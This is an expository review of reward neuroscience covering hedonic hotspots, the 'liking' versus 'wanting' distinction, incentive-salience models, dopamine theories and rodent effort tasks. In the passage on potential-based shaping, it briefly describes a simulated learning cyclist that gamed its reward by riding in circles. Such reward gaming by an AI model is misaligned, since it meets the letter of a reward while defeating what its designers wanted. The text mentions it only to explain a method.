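The accumbens hotspot is in the medial shell, the part of the accumbens nearest the midline. Its volume is about one cubic millimeter, less than a tenth of the whole accumbens according to Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*. Castro and colleagues put the ventral pallidum hotspot at about 0.8 cubic millimeters. Two more hotspots are in the cortex. *Opioid and orexin hedonic hotspots in rat orbitofrontal cortex and insula* reports that opioid and orexin drugs each increase hedonic reactions there. Another hotspot is in the parabrachial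 nucleus, a relay for taste signals in the brainstem.

| Hotspot | What increases hedonic reactions there | Coldspot in the same region |
|---|---|---|
| Accumbens medial shell, upper front quarter | Opioids, orexin, anandamide; muscimol in a strip near the front | Rear half of the medial shell |
| Ventral pallidum, rear half | Opioids, orexin, anandamide | Front half |
| Orbitofrontal cortex, toward the front and midline | Opioids, orexin | Toward the rear and side |
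| Insula, far rear | Opioids, orexin | Front |
| Parabrachial nucleus | Benzodiazepines, sedatives that strengthen GABA signalling | None reported |
| Olfactory tubercle, anteromedial part | DAMGO, orexin, muscimol | Anterolateral part (DAMGO only) |

The area that generates liking can be narrow. In *Desire and Dread from the Nucleus Accumbens*, muscimol injected into a strip of the medial shell about half a millimeter thick raised hedonic reactions to a mixture of sucrose and quinine from 19.5 to 34.3. Injections just in front of that strip produced no increase.

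Nearly all of this mapping comes from Kent Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan and its collaborators. They usually test about a dozen rats per site and score the videos by eye, so replication by other groups would be valuable. Morales and Berridge (2026) did show that the effect doesn't depend on drugs. They activated neurons in the cortex with laser light and again found that stimulating the two cortical hotspots increased "liking", while stimulating a strip between them reduced it.

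### Eating more without more "liking"

Food intake is not a reliable measure of "liking", because opioids in the accumbens can make rats eat more even where they reduce hedonic reactions. Castro and colleagues describe how the opioid DAMGO tripled hedonic reactions to sucrose when given in the hotspot, left them unchanged at most other sites in the medial shell, and reduced them in the coldspot. Yet the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever in the medial shell they received the drug.

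Drugs that activate the kappa opioid receptor increased hedonic reactions in the same hotspot but did not consistently increase eating anywhere in the medial shell.

Experiments with electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus had already shown that rats can eat more without showing more liking for the food. This region was long known as the brain's "feeding center", and some researchers thought that stimulating it made rats eat by making food taste better. Berridge and Valenstein tested this idea with taste reactivity. Stimulated rats ate more than four times as much, but their hedonic reactions to sucrose did not increase, and their aversive reactions either rose or stayed the same.

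### How the hotspots affect each other

Muscimol can increase "liking" even though it quiets neurons. A common explanation is that the main neurons of the accumbens and the tubercle inhibit other regions, including the ventral pallidum, so quieting them makes the pallidum more active.

Some independent evidence fits this. In *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026) recorded from one class of these inhibitory neurons while well-fed mice drank condensed milk. In the front of the medial shell, the neurons' activity dropped while the mice drank. Activating the same neurons with light made the mice lick less, but stimulation farther back had no significant effect. The study counted licks at a spout, which depend on "wanting" too, so its "hotspot" controls consumption and may not be a hedonic hotspot in the sense used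 here.

Injecting bicuculline into the pallidum should remove the inhibition there directly, because the drug blocks GABA receptors. But Castro and colleagues report that injections at every pallidal site made rats eat more without changing their taste reactions. Releasing the pallidum from inhibition therefore isn't enough to increase "liking". Perhaps the increase requires that only some pallidal neurons become active, or that opioid signals arrive at the same time.

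There is good evidence that opioid signals contribute to liking. Stimulating opioid receptors in either the accumbens or the pallidum hotspot increases hedonic reactions, but Berridge and colleagues report that blocking opioid receptors in the other hotspot can prevent this. Stimulating the accumbens also increases eating, and that increase continues even when opioid receptors in the pallidum are blocked. Other drugs also depend on opioid signals to increase hedonic reactions. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) reports that anandamide no longer increased hedonic reactions when injected with the opioid blocker naloxone. Naloxone also prevents benzodiazepines from increasing them.

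### Damage to the ventral pallidum

In 1962 Philip Teitelbaum and Alan Epstein reported that rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus stopped eating and resisted sweetened milk, letting it dribble from their mouths. Castro and colleagues explain that these large lesions extended into the ventral pallidum, but for years the result suggested that the hypothalamus made food pleasant. When Howard Cromwell and Berridge later made smaller lesions, damage to either region stopped rats from eating, but only pallidal damage made them react aversively to sucrose.

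Ho located the effect more precisely by killing neurons with a toxin in some rats and temporarily silencing them with GABA-like drugs in others. The rats refused all food, including M&Ms. In the control condition, sucrose produced an average of 27.6 hedonic reactions a minute. Silencing the rear of the pallidum and the area around it reduced this to 2.1, and killing neurons there reduced it to 7.4. Silencing the rear of the pallidum also raised aversive reactions to sucrose from 4.1 to 28.2 a minute.

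An animal that had only lost "liking" should react to sugar much as it does to water, but these rats reacted as if the sugar were bitter. Ho found that silencing the lateral hypothalamus reduced eating and hedonic reactions without increasing aversive ones, which is closer to a simple loss of "liking".

The extent of the damage also matters. Five rats that stopped eating and reacted aversively had lost an average of 74% of the neurons at the critical site, while four that stopped eating without reacting aversively had lost about 53%. This is too few rats to establish a threshold, but the figures suggest that a smaller loss may not produce aversion.

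One possible explanation is that the pallidum normally restrains lower circuits that produce aversive reactions, which would fit the thalamic rats' rejection of even sugar. Castro and colleagues call the rear of the pallidum the only known site where lesions or temporary silencing replace hedonic reactions with aversive ones. That claim is too strong for silencing, because their review also reports that GABA-like drugs in the rear of the accumbens shell reduce hedonic reactions to sweet tastes and increase aversive ones.

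Evidence for the pallidum's role comes from more than one laboratory. Shimura, Imaoka and Yamamoto also found aversive reactions to sweet tastes after silencing the pallidum with muscimol. In people, *The Neural Bases of Disgust for Cheese* reports lower activity in the ventral pallidum during disgust, but the scanner could not separate the front of the region from the rear.

Neurons in the pallidum hotspot also respond to a taste's value. Berridge and colleagues describe recordings in which these neurons fired more to sucrose than to very salty water. Once the rats were short of sodium and "liked" the salt, the neurons fired as vigorously to it as to sucrose.

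Some neurons in this hotspot respond to unpleasant tastes, though. In *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice*, Tanaka and Tanabe (2026) measured activity of *c-fos*, the gene that codes for Fos, after infusing bitter quinine, sweet saccharin or water. The gene was active in about 1.2% of cells in the rear pallidum after quinine and 0.3% after water, and saccharin did not significantly increase its activity over water. They suggest that sweetness may cause a strong burst of firing lasting only a few seconds, which this method could miss, while bitterness causes weaker but longer firing.

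### Amplifying "liking" and generating it

A brain site that can increase hedonic reactions may not be needed to produce them. Ho found that lesions in the ventral pallidum reduced hedonic reactions to sucrose, but lesions in the accumbens did not. Mitchell and colleagues found that naloxone in the accumbens hotspot stopped anandamide from increasing hedonic reactions but, when given alone, left normal reactions unchanged. The accumbens hotspot therefore seems to amplify hedonic reactions rather than produce them. The evidence is stronger that the rear of the pallidum helps generate "liking", because stimulating it can increase hedonic reactions and disabling it nearly abolishes them.

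Even for the pallidum, "generate" may be too strong a word, because the pallidum may mainly determine which brainstem movement, licking or gaping, a sweet taste evokes. For the other hotspots, an increase in hedonic reactions under a drug doesn't show whether losing the site would cause anhedonia. To find out, researchers have to damage or silence the site and check whether hedonic reactions to sugar fall.

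## How wanting is computed

The hotspot experiments measured how rats reacted once sugar was in their mouths. "Wanting" starts earlier, when a rat sees, hears or smells something it has learned to associate with sugar. According to incentive salience theory, each time such a cue appears, the brain works out how strongly the cue attracts the animal. It does so by combining what the animal has learned about the cue with the present state of its body. The smell of a bakery attracts a hungry person more than it attracts someone who has just eaten, even if both have learned the same thing about the smell.

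Berridge traces the idea to two psychologists. In the 1970s Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivating power of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that this power depends on hunger, thirst and similar states at the moment the animal meets the cue.

People may not notice their own wanting. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Terry Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for saline. The users said that both buttons delivered only saline, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

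### The kappa formula

In standard models of learning, the value of a cue is the total reward the animal expects from that point on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time *t*, including any cue, and $r_t$ is the reward tied directly to that cue. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An animal learns *V* over many trials, and *V* then changes only with new experience.

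Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, added a factor κ (kappa) for the body's present state. The incentive salience of a cue is then

$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = \tilde{r}(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \tilde{r} = \kappa r_t \ \text{ or } \ \tilde{r} = r_t + \log \kappa$$

If the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and the formula returns the learned value. An appetite or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1 and fullness lowers it below 1, but the learned value in memory stays the same.

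Suppose a sugar cue has a reward term of +1, a cue for disgustingly strong salt has −1, and no further reward follows either. With natural logarithms, the formula gives:

| State compared with training | κ | Sugar cue, multiplied | Salt cue, multiplied | Salt cue, log κ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less need | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Same need | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| More need | 3 | 3 | −3 | +0.1 |

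Multiplication works for the sugar cue, but it can't make the salt cue attractive. It would make a salt-starved rat avoid the salt cue three times as strongly. Adding log κ can make the cue attractive because it can change the sign of the cue's value.

Zhang and colleagues could have allowed a negative κ instead, but that would reverse the order of similar rewards. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the worst one the best. Adding 4 to each value gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order. Zhang and colleagues also give each appetite its own κ, so a need for salt raises the pull of salt cues but not of sugar cues.

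Zhang and colleagues choose between multiplying and adding according to whether the value changes sign, and they have no separate way to measure κ, so the formula makes no firm prediction about how large a change will be. It does predict that the change comes before any relearning. It also predicts that the change should mainly affect the cue closest to the reward, because κ acts only on $r_t$. Suppose an early cue predicts a later cue, which predicts sugar worth 1, and γ is 0.8. Tripling κ raises the value of the later cue from 1 to 3 and leaves the early one at 0.8.

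Zhang and colleagues describe a test of this in which rats learned such a series of two cues followed by sugar. Some rats then received repeated doses of amphetamine, which make the dopamine system more reactive. A month later, the researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum. Both the earlier doses and a fresh dose selectively strengthened the neurons' response to the later cue, as the formula predicts.

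### A cue for disgusting salt

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue could become attractive to an animal that had only had bad experiences of what the cue predicted. They fitted 12 rats with cheek tubes. Whenever one metal lever slid into the chamber with a sound, a salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sucrose, and a control lever came before nothing. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sucrose lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

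After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they had never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and were sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change significantly.

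The rats did not taste the salt again until then. Their hedonic reactions to it were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and their aversive reactions fell by more than half. Five days later, when their sodium had been restored, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt in the meantime.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why a stored value alone cannot easily account for this. A value of −1 does not specify what the bad outcome was, so a need for salt could not change the value of the salt lever in particular. The rats must have learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and their new state must have made that taste valuable.

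The result has some limits. Robinson and Berridge accept that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive. The need for salt also changed "liking". Over 80% of the rats made hedonic mouth or paw movements near the end of the salt lever's appearances, before they had tasted any salt while in need of it. The experiment therefore separates "wanting" from relearning but not from "liking".

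Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used tones instead of levers. Once the rats were short of sodium, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. As in the lever experiment, this happened before the rats had tasted salt again. Since a rat can't walk up to a tone, approach movements are unlikely to explain the firing.

The evidence that dopamine causes the change is weaker. Robinson and Berridge used Fos, a marker of neural activity, in 21 other rats. The salt lever and the sodium shortage together raised neural activity in the midbrain area that supplies dopamine to the accumbens, and Dayan and Berridge note that the shortage alone produced no significant rise there. But some of these comparisons involved only about seven rats, and Fos does not show that dopamine was necessary. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for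 sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens left salt appetite unchanged. That experiment did not test attraction to a cue, but it suggests that at least some motivation for salt does not need dopamine in the accumbens.

### Pavlovian-instrumental transfer

Pavlovian-instrumental transfer tests whether a cue makes an animal work harder for a reward. In one set of sessions, a rat hears a tone and then gets sugar, regardless of what it does. In other sessions, without the tone, it learns to press a lever for sugar. The experimenter then gives it the lever, delivers no sugar, and plays the tone from time to time, measuring how much faster the rat presses while the tone is on.

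The rat never learned to press in response to the tone, so pressing faster when it plays isn't simply a habit. It can't be a response to enjoying the sugar either, because the rat gets none during the test. Transfer still depends on learning, but it is a purer measure of "wanting" than an ordinary count of lever presses, where each reward can affect how hard the rat works for the next.

Dayan and Berridge distinguish two forms of transfer. In specific transfer, a cue makes an animal work harder for the reward that the cue predicts. In general transfer, it makes the animal work harder for a different reward, such as another food.

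Transfer can continue after a reward has lost its value. Dayan and Berridge discuss an experiment by Holland in which rats were trained extensively before the food was devalued. Afterward, the rats put their heads into the food dish less often when the cue came on, but the cue still made them work harder for that food. The cue may have come to evoke a vague idea of tasty food, without the details that would connect it to the devalued food. Whatever the explanation, strong transfer is not evidence that the animal still "likes" the reward.

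### Rival accounts of dopamine

Incentive salience is one of several theories of what dopamine does. They often predict the same behavior, but they differ about what should happen when dopamine rises:

| Account | What dopamine does | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive salience | Sets how strongly cues attract | Cues gain pull at once, without relearning |
| Prediction-error learning | Signals the gap between expected and actual reward | Behavior changes gradually, as the animal learns new values |
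| Activation and effort | Helps the animal overcome the work a reward requires | The animal accepts more work, but its preference between free foods stays the same |
| Energy budget | Adjusts how much energy the animal spends and how closely past rewards guide its choices | The animal is more active and less selective, but does not necessarily eat more |

**Prediction-error learning.** On this account, a burst or dip in dopamine reports the error δ in the animal's prediction, and the animal corrects its stored value by a fraction α of that error:

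$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

If a salt cue has a stored value of −1, salt is now worth +1, and α is 0.1, the rat would have to taste salt after the cue seven times before the cue's value became positive. The rats in the salt experiment didn't need to taste it even once. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which the stored value alone determines how strongly a cue attracts the rat.

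It isn't evidence that dopamine has no role in learning, and learning theorists can add bodily states to their models. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, adds a term for how far the body is from its normal balance.

Dopamine recordings also raise a problem for the kappa formula. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* compares the formula with an experiment by Cone and colleagues, in which rats learned that a cue predicted salt while they had enough sodium. When the rats were later tested short of sodium, their dopamine response to the cue stayed near baseline, whereas adding log κ should have produced a clear difference. The formula could still be right about behavior, but these recordings suggest that the dopamine response to a cue does not directly reflect the cue's incentive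 salience.

The same paper describes animals that learned to find food in one arm of a maze while hungry and in the other while fed. They later preferred the arm from the hungry sessions, whether or not they were hungry then. An animal's state during learning can therefore affect its preferences even after that state has changed.

John Salamone distinguishes the direction of motivation from its activation. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* defines direction as what an animal moves toward or away from, and activation as how vigorously and persistently it does so. Salamone argues that dopamine mainly supports activation and makes the animal less sensitive to the effort a reward requires.

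A change in how strongly effort deters an animal is easy to confuse with a change in "wanting". Suppose a pellet has a pull of 10 and the work to get it has a deterrent effect of 8, so the animal is barely willing to press a lever for it. Either raising the pull to 14 or cutting the deterrent effect to 4 would increase the margin from 2 to 6, and lever-pressing would look the same. If the food is free, though, reducing the deterrent effect of work makes no difference, while a stronger pull might still change which food the animal approaches. Salamone's effort experiments therefore also check which food animals prefer when the foods are freely available.

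A more direct approach is to record dopamine while the work gets harder. *Neural representation and modulation of volitional motivation in response to escalating efforts* concludes that dopamine activity in the accumbens tracked cue-triggered "wanting" but not the rising effort. This finding favors the incentive salience account but is not decisive, because a dopamine signal could be necessary for exerting effort even if it does not vary with effort.

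**Energy budget.** In *Putting desire on a budget*, Beeler, Frazier and Zhuang (2012) propose that dopamine matches an animal's energy use to how much energy is available. The animal can be active and explore when energy is plentiful, but when energy is scarce it should save effort and rely on what has brought rewards before.

One study used mice with a genetic change that keeps their dopamine levels high. The mice lived in cages where they got all their food by pressing levers. In one experiment, one lever required 20 presses per pellet and the other required between 40 and 200, and the two switched places every 20 to 40 minutes. Normal mice mostly pressed the lever that required fewer presses. The high-dopamine mice divided their effort equally between the two, although they noticed the switches just as well. In a learning model fitted to their choices, their learning rate was normal, but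 what they had learned had less influence on which lever they chose.

In another experiment, each pellet required two more presses than the last, and the requirement reset after a 30-minute break. The high-dopamine mice reached higher requirements before stopping, but they ate fewer meals, so their total food intake was no greater than that of normal mice. A one-hour test would have detected the extra effort within a meal but not the longer gaps between meals. When the mice could work for sweet food or eat ordinary chow for free, high dopamine again increased effort without changing the share of each food they ate.

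These results are a good reason not to treat hard work in a short session as a sign of a general increase in appetite. They are less of a problem for incentive salience than Beeler and colleagues suggest, because that theory concerns surges of motivation when a cue appears. A surge could produce a larger meal, and fullness could then delay the next one. The mice also had high dopamine all their lives, so their brains may have adapted in ways that a brief drug treatment would not cause.

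The theories can also be partly right together. *Thorndike's Law 2.0*, which compares them, points out that dopamine could do all of these things.

### "Liking" as an early estimate

Beeler and colleagues also found that mice preferred calorie-free sweet solutions to water but worked much less for them than for sucrose, and that this effort fell with each new session. They call this "liking" without "wanting", though they inferred the "liking" from what the mice drank.

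Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that "liking" and "wanting" are based on assessments of food made at different times. Survival depends on nutrition, but the gut takes a long time to measure it. By then the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to tell which action led to the good meal. Taste gives an immediate guess at the food's nutritional value. In Dayan's account, "liking" is this guess, and the gut's later measurement determines how much the animal comes to "want" the food.

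The mathematics comes from potential-based shaping, a method for speeding up learning in machines. Programmers often give a learning program extra rewards for making progress, but these can backfire. A simulated cyclist that earns points for moving toward a goal may learn to ride in circles, collecting points on each lap. Andrew Ng and colleagues avoided this by giving each situation a score φ, an estimate of its long-run worth, and rewarding only changes in the score. Leaving out discounting, the prediction error becomes

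$$\delta_t = r_t + [\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)] + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A cyclist who goes round in a circle gains and loses the same amount, so circling earns nothing.

For a food, φ rises when the animal tastes it and falls back to zero when the gut signals its nutritional value. If a sweet food has a φ of 1 and a nutritional value of 1, the animal gets a signal of +1 at the first taste. The later signal is zero, because the nutrition adds 1 and the fall in φ subtracts 1. If the food has no nutritional value, the later signal is −1, which cancels the first. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that the processes behind "wanting" have to repay.

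Dayan simulated three flavors to see what happens when the guess is wrong:

| Flavor | Taste estimate φ | Nutritional worth | Learned value at first | Learned value in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland but nutritious | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly | 2 |
| Sweet but without nutrition | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly | 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly | 1 |

Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested these three together, so the table gives predictions. Some results fit them. When researchers give a rat one substance to lick while a tube puts another into its stomach, how much the rat goes on consuming depends mainly on what is in its stomach. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose, but it seems to produce little "wanting" after it reaches the gut.

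Nutrition doesn't always fully correct the first guess, though. Dayan notes that experience changes "liking" much less than it changes "wanting", whereas full correction should make animals "like" a nourishing flavor as much as they "want" it. Timing is also a problem, because φ would have to stay high until digestion finished. In a simulation where it faded early, the learned value rose, dipped for a while and then recovered. The simulations also keep the animal's bodily state fixed, so they do not explain how a salt cue can become attractive overnight.

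In the model, if an animal lost "liking" but its gut signals and dopamine still worked, φ would be zero for every food, and all foods would behave like the bland but nutritious one. The animal would learn slowly what was worth eating, but it would eventually value each food as much as a healthy animal does. A rat that had learned to press for sugar before the loss might go on pressing normally. An experimenter would be more likely to notice the loss by testing how quickly the rat came to seek out an unfamiliar food, or by measuring its taste reactions.

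## Progressive-ratio and effort-choice tasks

Researchers usually measure "wanting" by how much work an animal will do for a reward. In a progressive-ratio schedule, each successive reward requires more responses, until the animal stops. In an effort-choice task, the animal can work for a better reward or take a poorer one for little or no work. In both tasks the animal has to act before it tastes the reward, so its score depends on its motivation, but also on its strength, its hunger and what other food is available.

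### How a progressive-ratio schedule works

The animal first learns that pressing a lever brings food. In *A ventral hippocampus to nucleus accumbens pathway regulates impulsivity*, rats had six daily sessions in which one press, and later three, earned a pellet rich in fat and sugar. On the test day, the number of presses required rose after every pellet.

Many laboratories set the price with a formula from Richardson and Roberts (1996), in *Progressive Ratio Schedules in Drug Self-Administration Studies in Rats*. The number of responses required for the *n*th reward is

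$$5e^{0.2n} - 5$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. The first eight requirements are 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 20. The next eight, as *Mobilization of endocannabinoids by midbrain dopamine neurons is required for the encoding of reward prediction* lists them, are 25, 32, 40, 50, 62, 77, 95 and 118. The first few rewards are cheap, so even a poorly motivated animal earns something. Later, each reward costs about a quarter more than the one before. In both of these studies the session ended when the animal had gone 20 minutes without earning a pellet. The breakpoint is the last requirement it completed.

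Suppose one rat stops after completing 95 presses for a single pellet, and another stops after completing 20:

| Measure | Rat that stops after 95 | Rat that stops after 20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards earned | 15 | 8 | 47% lower |
| Breakpoint | 95 | 20 | 79% lower |
| Presses on completed requirements | 450 | 69 | 85% lower |

The second rat looks nearly twice as impaired if the experimenter reports presses instead of rewards. A single pellet can also change the breakpoint substantially. If the first rat had earned one more, its reward count would have risen by 7% but its breakpoint by 24%.

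The choice of measure can decide whether a result is statistically significant. *Mitofusin-2 in ventral striatal D1 neurons regulates effort-based motivation* tested male mice after reducing the activity of one gene in certain neurons of the accumbens. Their breakpoint was significantly lower than that of normal mice (p = 0.04), but their number of correct responses was not (p = 0.07). These results don't show that reducing the gene's activity affected the breakpoint but not the amount of work.

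Breakpoints from different schedules are not comparable. *Long-Term Effects of Chronic Intermittent Ethanol Exposure in Adolescent and Adult Rats* used a steeper schedule than Richardson and Roberts, beginning with 5, 8, 11, 16 and 23 presses. A rat that completes the 94-press ratio on that schedule has earned 10 pellets with 356 presses in total, whereas a rat that completes the 95-press ratio on the Richardson and Roberts schedule has earned 15 with 450. The ethanol study also ended the session after an hour without a pellet, while some laboratories wait only two minutes. A rat that rests for three minutes and then resumes pressing would get a lower breakpoint under the two-minute rule.

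### What else changes the breakpoint

Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, object to the common practice of treating the breakpoint as a measure of how rewarding something is. They point out that rats stop earlier if the experimenter raises the lever, even though the pellet is the same. A weak or tired rat could stop early for a similar reason.

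The quality of the reward should matter too, and experimenters often vary it. *S-Equol mitigates motivational deficits and dysregulation associated with HIV-1*, for example, ran the schedule with five strengths of sucrose between 1% and 30%. Hunger has a clear effect. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, Randall, Pardo and colleagues (2012) let 32 rats eat freely before a session, and the rats then pressed less and reached a lower requirement. When Salamone's group put ordinary chow on the chamber floor, eight rats pressed much less for their pellets, although neither the pellets nor the lever had changed.

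An animal may also stop because it has not yet learned that persisting brings a reward. The endocannabinoid study ran four progressive-ratio sessions and reported only the last, and Randall and colleagues trained their rats for weeks before testing any drug. This practice makes the scores steadier, but an animal with a learning deficit could still be at a disadvantage.

Delay is harder to remove. At two presses per second, 20 presses take 10 seconds and 95 take about 48, so later pellets require more waiting as well as more work. A rat that stops when the requirement reaches 95 presses may be avoiding the effort or the wait.

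### A task with costly resets

In *A progressive ratio task with costly resets reveals adaptive effort-delay tradeoffs*, Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues (2025) gave rats a way to avoid having to press a lever many times for a sucrose pellet. On one lever, the first pellet required one press, and the requirement rose by one press with each pellet. Pressing a second lever reset the requirement to one press, but both levers then retracted for either 10 or 60 seconds. On other days the second lever did nothing, which made the task an ordinary progressive-ratio schedule. No signal marked which version was running, so the rats had to try the second lever to find out.

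Rivera and colleagues worked out how many pellets a rat should earn before each reset to get food as fast as possible. Let *T* be the reset delay, *h* the time needed to collect and eat a pellet, and *p* the number of presses per second. If the rat earns *n* pellets per bout, the average time per pellet is

$$\frac{T}{n} + h + \frac{n+1}{2p}$$

A longer bout spreads the delay over more pellets but makes the average pellet cost more presses. The two effects balance at about

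$$n = \sqrt{2pT}$$

At two presses per second, the best whole number is 6 pellets for a 10-second delay, and 15 or 16 (a tie) for a 60-second delay. (Rivera and colleagues give 6 and 15 as the optima for one press per second, but their own formula gives 4 or 5 and 11 at that speed.)

The rats adjusted to the delay in the right direction, typically earning 7 or 8 pellets before a 10-second reset and about 12 before a 60-second one. They averaged 328 pellets per 45-minute session with the 10-second reset and 210 with the 60-second one, against 67 on the ordinary schedule. Rats with a higher optimum, given their own pressing speed, also worked longer bouts (r = 0.81). But the typical bout was longer than the optimum in 85 of 87 sessions.

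This helps to separate effort from delay. A rat that mainly dislikes pressing should reset often and accept the wait, while one that mainly dislikes waiting should reset rarely and keep pressing. Both might stop early on an ordinary schedule. The separation isn't complete, because a long bout of pressing also takes time. The rat also has to learn what the second lever does. One female pressed it only four times across all sessions, and the researchers left her out of the analysis. In the model, her few presses would have counted as a strong dislike of waiting, although she may never have discovered the reset.

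Rats that reached high breakpoints on the ordinary schedule also worked longer bouts in the reset versions, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. Rivera and colleagues take this as a sign that all three versions measure how sensitive a rat is to the work required. That is plausible, but pressing speed could explain part of the correlation, since a rat that presses fast gets further in 45 minutes and also has reason to work longer bouts.

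### Choosing between work and an easier reward

On a progressive-ratio schedule, an animal can only keep pressing or stop. An effort-choice task also gives it something else to do, so the experimenter can learn from what it does after it stops pressing.

Salamone and colleagues describe the most common version of the effort-choice task. A hungry rat can press a lever five times for a tasty pellet or eat ordinary chow from the floor. Healthy rats get most of their food by pressing and eat little chow. After a low or moderate dose of a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, they press less and eat much more chow. The same doses don't change how much the rats eat, or which food they prefer, when both are available without pressing. This is a low-effort bias, a shift toward the option that takes less effort while preference between freely available rewards stays the same.

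In the barrier maze, one arm of a T-shaped maze holds four pellets behind a barrier and the other holds two pellets with nothing in the way. Rats with reduced dopamine choose the two pellets more often than healthy rats do. Three variations help to explain why:

- With no barrier, they mostly choose the four pellets, so they still prefer more food and remember where it is.
- With a barrier in one arm and nothing in the other, they climb, so they are physically able to.
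- With a barrier in both arms, mice on the dopamine blocker haloperidol choose as they normally would.

Salamone and colleagues also review a lever version by Floresco and colleagues, in which rats chose between two pellets for one press and four pellets for 2, 5, 10 or 20 presses. The dopamine blocker flupenthixol made them choose the four-pellet lever less often, and the effect did not depend on how long the pellets took to arrive. So in this case at least, the rats were avoiding work and not just delay.

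These tasks nearly all use food, and most use hungry animals, so anything that changes appetite can change the result. *The Effort-Based Forage Task* (Grayson, Xeni and colleagues, 2025) uses nesting material instead. A mouse with free access to food and water can go through a tube to a box containing 18 grams of the material, pull strands out through small holes and carry them home. After two hours, the experimenter weighs what the mouse has taken. Smaller holes make the job harder, so testing the same mouse with several sizes shows how strongly the extra effort deters it. The mouse needs a few days to get used to the arena but no lever training.

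The task does not rely on hunger, but other bodily needs can still affect it. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, note that nests help small rodents keep warm, so a mouse that feels cold may forage more. Grayson and colleagues recommend keeping holding rooms within a degree of 21.5°C. They also report that antidepressants affected foraging and lever tasks differently, which suggests that the tasks measure somewhat different kinds of motivation.

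### Tetrabenazine and the low-effort bias

Tetrabenazine prevents neurons from storing dopamine and related messengers for release, and it depletes striatal dopamine the most. Doctors prescribe it for Huntington's disease, and its side effects include depression and fatigue. Randall, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The VMAT-2 Inhibitor Tetrabenazine Affects Effort-Related Decision Making*, gave it to 14 rats that could either press a lever for pellets on a progressive-ratio schedule or eat free chow. Each pellet required one press at first, and the requirement rose by one press after every 15 pellets. Each rat received every dose and a drug-free injection in varying order, one week apart.

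The rats differed enormously even without the drug, so the researchers divided them into the seven that pressed most after the drug-free injection and the seven that pressed least. The table gives group averages for a 30-minute session:

| Dose (mg/kg) | High group: presses | High group: highest price reached | High group: chow eaten (g) | Low group: presses | Low group: chow eaten (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
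| 0 | 1,059 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 82 | 9.5 |
| 0.25 | 614 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 88 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 338 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 56 | 9.6 |
| 0.75 | 174 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 47 | 9.2 |
| 1.0 | 101 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 31 | 9.3 |

At the highest dose, the high group pressed about a tenth as much as usual and ate 3 grams more chow. The low group was already eating mainly chow, so it could increase its chow intake only a little. Averaged across all 14 rats, the change in chow intake was not significant, which obscured the increase in the high group.

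The table probably exaggerates the high group's decline a little. Randall and colleagues sorted the rats by their pressing in the drug-free session and then used that same session as the baseline. Some rats must have got into the high group because they pressed more than usual that day, and they would have pressed less in another drug-free session. This can't explain why pressing kept falling as the dose rose.

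The drug's effects differed from those expected if it had simply reduced appetite. In the 2012 experiments by Randall and colleagues, rats that had already eaten their fill pressed less and ate less chow, as did rats given AM251, a drug thought to suppress appetite. Haloperidol at 0.1 mg/kg reduced pressing without reducing chow intake. In the 2014 study, ecopipam, which blocks a different dopamine receptor, reduced pressing at doses from 0.05 to 0.2 mg/kg and significantly increased chow intake at the two higher doses.

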